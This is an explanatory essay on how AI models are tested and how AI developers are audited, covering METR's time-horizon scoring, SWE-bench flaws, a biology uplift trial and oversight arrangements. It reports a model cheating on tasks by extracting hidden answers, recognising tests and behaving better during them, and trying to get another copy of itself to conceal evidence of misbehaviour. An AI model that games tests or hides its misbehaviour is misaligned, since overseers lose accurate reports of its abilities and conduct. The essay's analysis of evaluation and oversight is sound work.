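The review covers conference papers published up to 2024, so it doesn't include the private tests that companies and governments use for the most dangerous capabilities. Its reviewers also had to make judgements, and when two of them read the same paper they agreed only moderately. But they could fairly easily check whether a paper offered any evidence that its benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 47% of the papers offered none.

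### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out long software tasks. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the horizon is different from how long the model can keep running.

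GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's test result depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

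| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

An invented example shows how one model can produce such different results. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 16 hours. If the tester leaves out the four cheating attempts, the model has solved three of six tasks, so its horizon is exactly 16 hours, but with so few tasks the true success rate could be anywhere from 12% to 88%.

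A model that steals the answer has shown some skill at hacking but has not shown that it can write the program, so counting the theft as a success overstates its programming ability. Counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving the attempt out assumes that the model would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheated mainly on tasks it found hard.

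If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's usual rule and covered under the other two. The law would therefore have to specify how to score cheating. The scoring also affects how the model compares with others. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

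METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on the general trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. This is a reasonable way to judge a model that is probably well short of that level, but it would be much less satisfactory for a model close to it.

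### Correct answers marked wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs in published software. A model reads a description of each bug and changes the code, and automatic tests check the result. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after software engineers removed tasks that had bad descriptions or unfair tests. Between the summer of 2025 and early 2026 the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, so OpenAI investigated why models were still failing.

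OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function with a particular name that the description didn't mention. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

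OpenAI audited only problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If nobody could solve them honestly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and a model scoring 80.9% might be close to perfect on the rest. By auditing only the failures, OpenAI would also have missed most tests with the opposite flaw of accepting wrong answers.

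Memory, by contrast, raised the scores. The problems and their solutions are on the internet, and every advanced model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% represents 30 problems, so memory alone could explain it, though nobody knows how much it contributed.

A score on this benchmark therefore reflects a mix of programming skill, luck in guessing what the tests require, and exposure to the answers. OpenAI has said that tracking programming skills is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, so errors in these scores can affect safety decisions. It stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks also had serious flaws.

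### Measuring biological uplift in a laboratory

"Uplift" is how much more someone can do with an AI model than without it. Most tests estimate it indirectly by asking models questions about biology, and the best models now outperform experts on several such benchmarks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured it directly. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

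The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A result of "no difference", like a search in Iraq that found nothing, is only as informative as the test's chance of detecting a difference. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group to succeed. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

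The trial makes a very large effect unlikely. Even if AI had multiplied the success rate by 2.6, only about 17% of novices would have completed the core tasks. So the mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into capable virologists within eight weeks, even with their safety filters switched off.

A regulator who defines uplift as producing finished viruses would see none in these results, but one who defines it as how far a novice gets would see some. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. Hong and colleagues later combined results across tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 40%,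 though the true effect could be anything from a moderate reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

Even a precise estimate would not determine what counts as "significant". Suppose AI raised the success rate on the core tasks by a third, so that about 88 out of 1,000 people like these would succeed instead of 66. Whether those 22 additional successes are a serious problem depends on how many people want to build such a virus, which no laboratory trial can measure.

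The trial provides little evidence about the much more capable models released since then, or about people who are better at using them. It provides none about trained biologists, who can tell when a model is wrong. The novices often couldn't, and the models frequently gave them incorrect DNA sequences. But the researchers made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone by providing the equipment and materials and splitting the project into separate tasks.

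Models that beat experts on written questions gave novices little measurable help with laboratory work in the trial, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A high score on a biology benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model helps novices. It may be better evidence that the model helps experts, whom the trial did not include.

### What the popular benchmarks cover

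*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the benchmarks that AI companies commonly report cover the risks in the EU Code. It compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the Code's lists of 13 capabilities and nine "propensities", or tendencies to behave in a certain way.

The researchers had too many questions to label by hand, so they used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose it over other models because its labels agreed best with those experts had given to 597 questions. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

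| What the question tests | Number of questions | Average share of a benchmark's relevant questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up ("hallucinate") | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Cyberattack capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight, copying or improving itself, or automating AI research | 0 | 0% |

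The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels.

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the categories under the Code's four main risks. Loss of control received 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total. This overstates the coverage, because 813 of them concern "misalignment with human intent", and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. Only 31 questions concern any other aspect of loss of control. Harmful manipulation appears to have 88% coverage, but mainly because the researchers counted hallucination and bias towards it. A model that gets a history question wrong isn't necessarily good at manipulating people.

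The labelling is least certain for the rare categories. If only a few dozen questions in 194,955 concern loss of control, the experts' 597 questions probably included hardly any, so the agreement scores don't show how well the model recognised such questions. The counts also depend on how strictly the model applied each category. MMLU, the largest of the six benchmarks, has sections on virology and computer security, but the model labelled only 16 of its questions as testing CBRN capabilities and 29 as testing cyberattack capabilities.

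The choice of benchmarks also explains much of the result. MMLU, which repurposes exam questions, and BBQ, which is designed to detect social bias, supply 89% of the questions. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and acknowledge that companies also use specialised and often confidential tests by groups such as METR. The zeros therefore apply only to six popular benchmarks, and do not mean that nobody tests whether a model can evade oversight. They do show that a company could report thousands of test results without saying anything about loss of control.

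More suitable tests have since become easier to find. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and sorted them under the Code's four risks, including loss of control. They tested 18 models on them and published the results on a website. But they say that their coverage of the risks is uneven and that experts could reasonably disagree about which benchmarks belong under which risk. They also did not repeat the 2025 count, so their work doesn't show whether companies now report more relevant results.

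Emmerson and colleagues reword each item in four ways and also place it in a simulated workplace. Their website lets users choose between average and worst-case scores. The worst-case score counts only the model's worst response to each item, and it is 14 to 37 points lower than the average. Some of this gap would appear even if bad behaviour were random. A model that behaves badly at random 5% of the time has an average score of 95%, but it will behave badly at least once in five versions of an item 23% of the time, so its worst-case score is 77%. The average is more useful for predicting ordinary use, while the worst case is more relevant if an attacker can keep rewording a request until it works.

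### Why the easy questions dominate

Exam questions already exist, and a computer can mark them in seconds. The biology trial, by comparison, took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time and produced nine successes. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81% of benchmarks relied at least partly on checking whether an answer exactly matched the correct one. This method works for a chemistry question but not for deciding whether a model tried to deceive its supervisor.

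Prandi and colleagues also point out that researchers built many of these benchmarks when the obvious problems with language models were false statements and prejudice, and few models could do anything on their own. Companies have kept reporting them, partly because a score is more useful when every competitor has published one. Tests of dangerous capabilities are also harder to share, since a good set of questions about making a weapon could help someone make one.

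A company that adds another 10,000 exam questions appears to be testing more thoroughly, just as a labour inspector whose manager counts visits appears to do better work by making more of them. Five good experiments on whether a model resists shutdown would reveal more about loss of control than the extra questions.

### When a model recognises the test

Some AI models can tell when they are being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it normally behaves.

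Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model would sabotage work if it could get away with it, and has a test that would expose such a model 80% of the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to 5%. But if such a model had a 50% chance of recognising the test, and behaved well whenever it did, the test would expose it only 40% of the time, and a pass would leave a 13% chance of sabotage. If the model had a 90% chance of recognising the test, a pass would leave 19%, barely below the original 20%. These figures are invented, and developers generally don't know the real ones. Repeating the same test doesn't help much if the model recognises it every time.

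Bad results remain informative. If a model deletes a log during a test to hide its mistake, we know it can behave that way. Tests of capability are less affected by a model realising that it is being tested, because it can't solve a hard problem just by realising this. But it could deliberately do badly, so a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying.

Carmakers have exploited the same weakness. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Researchers helped expose this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to monitor what models do in real use. OpenAI monitored its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol and found incidents that it shared with METR, including the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

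METR found this somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch this misbehaviour, it would probably catch more serious kinds too. This is reasonable if the more serious kinds are equally easy to detect. METR added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Developers would then need other evidence to tell a safer model from one that hides its misbehaviour better. METR says this requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which outside testers rarely have.

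### The case for testing anyway

The tests are still useful. Testers can establish that a model has a dangerous capability by getting it to demonstrate it once, under conditions they understand, although they can't establish its absence in the same way. Unlike a compute threshold, a test can reveal the capability before release, when the developer can still add safeguards or keep the model private.

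Imperfect tests are also useful for tracking change, and a rough measurement is enough when a model is far below a dangerous level of capability. In 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The true value could have been anywhere from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range was consistent with METR's view that the model was a small step up from earlier ones and unlikely to automate AI research or to copy itself and operate independently.

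Testing has also been the main way to find faults in the tests themselves. OpenAI discovered the faults in SWE-bench Verified by investigating why models kept failing, and only laboratory work with novices could show how little the biology benchmarks revealed about novices. This work took skilled people weeks or months, so developers can't do it for every benchmark. They could start with the few tests that determine whether they release a model.

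Developers can avoid some of the other problems with little effort by writing down, before testing, what counts as cheating and how they will score it, whether the average or the worst case matters, and how large an effect they need to be able to detect. They can then publish the results under the other scoring rules too, as METR did. When Emmerson and colleagues surveyed 21 users of their website, 20 said they understood what a score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. A company that publishes only its most favourable score will therefore mislead many readers.

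## Audits of AI developers: what the auditor is asked to confirm

AI companies run most tests of their models themselves and decide which results to publish. Governments, and lately some of the companies, want outsiders to check this work. A clean audit report can mean very different things, because an auditor could be confirming any of three claims:

- Adherence: the company followed its own safety framework, the policy that sets out which tests it will run and how it will act on the results.
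- Soundness: following that framework keeps the risk acceptably low.
- Safety: this particular model is safe.

A framework might require the company to ask a model 2,000 biology questions before release. An auditor checks adherence by looking for 2,000 dated results. To check soundness, she has to find out whether such questions predict how much the model would help someone make a virus. The laboratory trial with novices suggests that they predict it poorly. To check safety, she has to test the model herself and decide how much danger is too much.

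An auditor who checks only whether companies follow their frameworks can give the same clean report to two companies with very different risks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one new model in ten has a dangerous flaw. A company with a sound framework catches 90% of the flawed models before release, so about 1% of the models it releases are dangerous. A company with a poor framework catches 20%, so about 8% are. Both companies would pass the audit if they followed their frameworks fully.

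### What auditors would check under each law

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of AI developers starting in 2028. An auditor needs a written standard to measure the company against. There is no agreed standard for a safe model, so the natural choice is the company's own framework, and an audit against that framework mainly tests whether the company follows it.

Under an early draft of California's law on frontier AI, an auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially followed its safety protocol, and where the protocol was too unclear to tell. Legislators removed the audits before they passed the law in 2025.

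Two other Californian bills took different approaches. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers who met them. A certified developer would have had a defence if someone sued over harm its model caused. This gets closer to soundness because the company no longer writes the standard, but the organisations would have competed for developers' business and might have offered easy standards to win it. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state, given the public a way to report their misconduct, and restricted them from taking jobs with companies they had audited.

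The European Commission has had the strongest powers since August 2026. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It may do this to check whether the developer is complying with the AI Act, when documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate systemic risk. Investigating systemic risk is close to checking whether the model is safe. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers also assess for themselves whether they followed their framework and whether it is adequate.

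Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that let the US Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, evaluate models before and after release. The Decoder reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in June 2026, calling for compulsory tests by qualified outsiders and an agency that could block a dangerous model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

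Outsiders can also check soundness by examining the company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. An auditor checking only adherence could have stopped after confirming that Anthropic had published the report.

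### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three.

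The external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so the audit mainly checks whether the company follows its own plans. A company that intended to monitor a tenth of its AI agents' actions, and did so, would pass. The controls have more ambitious goals, such as ensuring that models don't break into other computer systems, but an auditor can confirm that a detection system operates as intended without knowing how many break-ins it would miss.

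The Accord's signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* objects that both words are unfalsifiable. Its author worked for the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, whose agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. A government lawyer there would replace "should" with "will" or "shall". This criticism of the wording is slightly too harsh, because the companies also state in the Accord's last sentence that they "are committed to doing this". But the Accord set no deadlines or penalties and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, names no common auditor or single testing method.

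CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies later agreed, on 3 December, to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

The deadline for hiring an auditor is an improvement because anyone can check whether a company has met it. But companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and until those standards exist, each auditor can only check a company against what that company has written down.

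### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who arrives after training sees a finished model and the records the company kept. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve AI more slowly so that work on risks could keep up. He wanted every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trained its models and the results. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match this.

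Access during training includes checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages. Suppose a finished model never lies about its work in tests. It may have become honest, or it may have learned to recognise tests. An evaluator has reason to suspect the second explanation if she can see that an earlier checkpoint lied often and that the next round of training punished lies only when a simple detector flagged them. Testing only the finished model would not give her that reason.

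Anthropic put much of the proposal into practice on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity group reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish.

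Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that regulators appoint bank examiners, while Anthropic chose METR and could presumably choose someone else next year. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious pressure, the one that led Gujarat's auditors to report false readings. METR still depends on the companies for access, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

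The team is also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He is right if the team is looking for one hidden problem, but six people can read a random sample of a few hundred incident records, which would probably reveal a widespread failure. They would need a complete list of records to sample from and enough knowledge of the company to recognise the failure.

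### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI first tried a short pilot. From 21 July to 11 August, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at the company to examine how it monitored its own AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

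On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of alignment, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

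- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it when OpenAI used them internally.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are much easier to check than "the model is safe", because each can be tested against particular evidence, such as training data or logs of internal use. They also depend on one another. If a model can hide its reasoning, a log with no suspicious reasoning is weak evidence that the model attempted nothing, so how far an auditor can rely on the claim about internal use depends largely on the claim about detection.

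Critics say these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. That is a serious obstacle for an employee who wants to report a problem without the company's knowledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and in many cases approves the individual researchers. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

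OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its assessors can also ask to speak to other employees, and OpenAI isn't allowed to demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say that it refused. The public would then know that the report has a gap but couldn't tell whether the missing finding mattered.

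### Inspection by the state in China

Rules in force since August 2023 let Chinese regulators inspect companies that offer generative AI to the public, so the regulators don't have to negotiate for access. On request, a company must explain the source, size and types of its training data, how people labelled it, and how its algorithms work.

The same rules require content to reflect "core socialist values", which is at least as vague as "safe". A 2024 technical standard set numerical thresholds for part of this requirement. Staff must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. A sample of that size gives the share of unacceptable items to within about 0.6 percentage points, which is good for judging the general character of the data but nearly useless for finding rare, dangerous documents. If one document in a million explained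 how to make a nerve agent, 4,000 checks would have a 0.4% chance of including one.

Chinese inspectors therefore have a firmer legal right to see the data and algorithms than METR has at Anthropic, but they mainly apply a different standard, set by the state and concerned largely with the content of a model's output. Regulators publish lists of approved services but not the detailed assessments, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the inspections are.

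### Passing one audit after another

Permanent oversight gives a company time to learn what its auditor checks. Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated this in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*. A firm reports a figure to an auditor in each of 12 rounds, which represent six years of twice-yearly reports. The auditor checks some of the rounds and raises an alarm if the reported figure differs from the true one by more than chance would explain.

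The program tests five audit policies against five kinds of misleading reporting, with 30 random variations of each pairing. The table shows two of these kinds of reporting. In both, the firm overstates its figure by five percentage points.

| Audit policy | Average rounds before an alarm, ample evidence | Average rounds before an alarm, thin evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.0 | Never |
| Every third round | 2.0 | Never |
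| Four rounds chosen at random | 1.3 | Never |
| Every third round, with a minimum amount of evidence | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| More audits after a suspicious result | 4.0 | Never |

A firm with less evidence can overstate its results by more without being caught, because the auditor has to allow for chance error in a small sample. If a figure near 50% rests on 1,000 cases, the auditor raises an alarm at an overstatement of about 3 points. With 100 cases, the threshold is about 10 points, so an overstatement of 5 points always passes, however often the auditor checks. Requiring a minimum sample helps, although it would also flag an honest firm that has few cases.

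None of the five policies caught a firm that knew the audit dates and was honest only on those dates. When the dates were random and secret, the auditor caught both of the simpler kinds of overstatement that Burnat and Davidson tried, in all 30 runs.

These results come entirely from simulation. Burnat and Davidson did not fit their numbers to any real company, and the simulated firms have no gains or penalties, so the results don't show whether a real firm would want to behave this way. The finding about timing is still credible, because American air was dirtier on days when everyone knew the monitors were off. A larger problem for AI audits is that the simulated auditor always knows the true figure. An evaluator at Anthropic estimating how likely a model is to deceive people has no such figure to compare with the company's report.

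### What accountants do about vagueness

Critics say that adherence audits produce paperwork, and that the public will take a clean report to mean the model is safe. Defenders reply that auditors can check procedures now, while nobody can certify safety, and that audits leave records and show which standards need more precise wording. Amodei argues for embedded evaluators partly because they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that AI's risks depend heavily on how people build it. If that is true, evidence about how a company works is also evidence about its models, but only if the company's methods are good.

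Financial auditors have faced a similar problem for over a century, because accounts must present a company's finances fairly and "fairly" has no exact meaning. The auditor gives "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the accounts contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts.

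Auditors usually turn materiality into a sum of money, often starting from about 5% of profit before tax. This makes sampling possible. Suppose customers owe a company $100 million and the auditor can tolerate an error of $5 million. If $5 million is false, she has a 95% chance of finding a false invoice by picking 60 of those dollars at random and checking their invoices. Materiality sets p in the sampling formula from the opening section. The threshold still leaves room for judgement. American regulators warned in 1999 that an error below 5% can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit.

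An AI auditor can't add up failures in dollars, because a late incident report and a skipped test for biological weapons have no common unit. She could still apply the idea behind materiality by treating a departure from the framework as material if it could have changed the decision to train or release the model. If a company asked 1,950 biology questions instead of 2,000, for example, the departure would matter a great deal for a model that scored just below the limit but hardly at all for one that scored far below it.

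Accountants also have better wording than "operating as intended". When American auditors examine a large company's internal financial controls, they must check both that the controls are well designed and that they work. Adding the same requirement to the Accord would require the auditors to assess soundness.

### How well financial audits work

The evidence on financial audits gives the critics considerable support. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects American auditors, found that in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support the opinion. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. The PCAOB picks many of these audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct. Even so, these auditors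 have experience, detailed standards and a common unit of measurement, all of which AI evaluators lack.

Audits of controls have a poor record of giving early warning. Rice and Weber (2012) found that only a minority of companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak internal controls had reported those weaknesses while the accounts were wrong. The German payments company Wirecard received clean audits for years before it collapsed in 2020, when €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold turned out to be missing.

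But accounting standards have also become sharper. In 1938 investigators discovered that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, did not exist. Much of it was recorded as stock in warehouses that did not exist either. The auditors had followed the usual practice of the time, which did not require them to inspect the stock. The next year, the profession made it standard for auditors to attend stock counts. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, because the profession had done too little to police itself.

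The defenders are therefore right that standards can improve, but accounting standards often improved only after a scandal. Accounting fraud also tends to come to light, because a company that reports money it doesn't have eventually fails to pay someone. An AI company with a poor framework could pass its audits for years without a visible failure, and the first failure might be much worse than a bankruptcy. AI auditors would do better to look for faults in their standards before then, for example by reporting every commitment that was too vague to check, as the early Californian draft would have required.

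Someone also has to be able to check the auditors' work. American financial auditors must keep their working papers for seven years, and the PCAOB can read them. In OpenAI's summer pilot, the evaluators used computers that never left the building and gave the company a 61-page report. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the broad summary released to the public, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. The company under review therefore controls who sees the records of that review.
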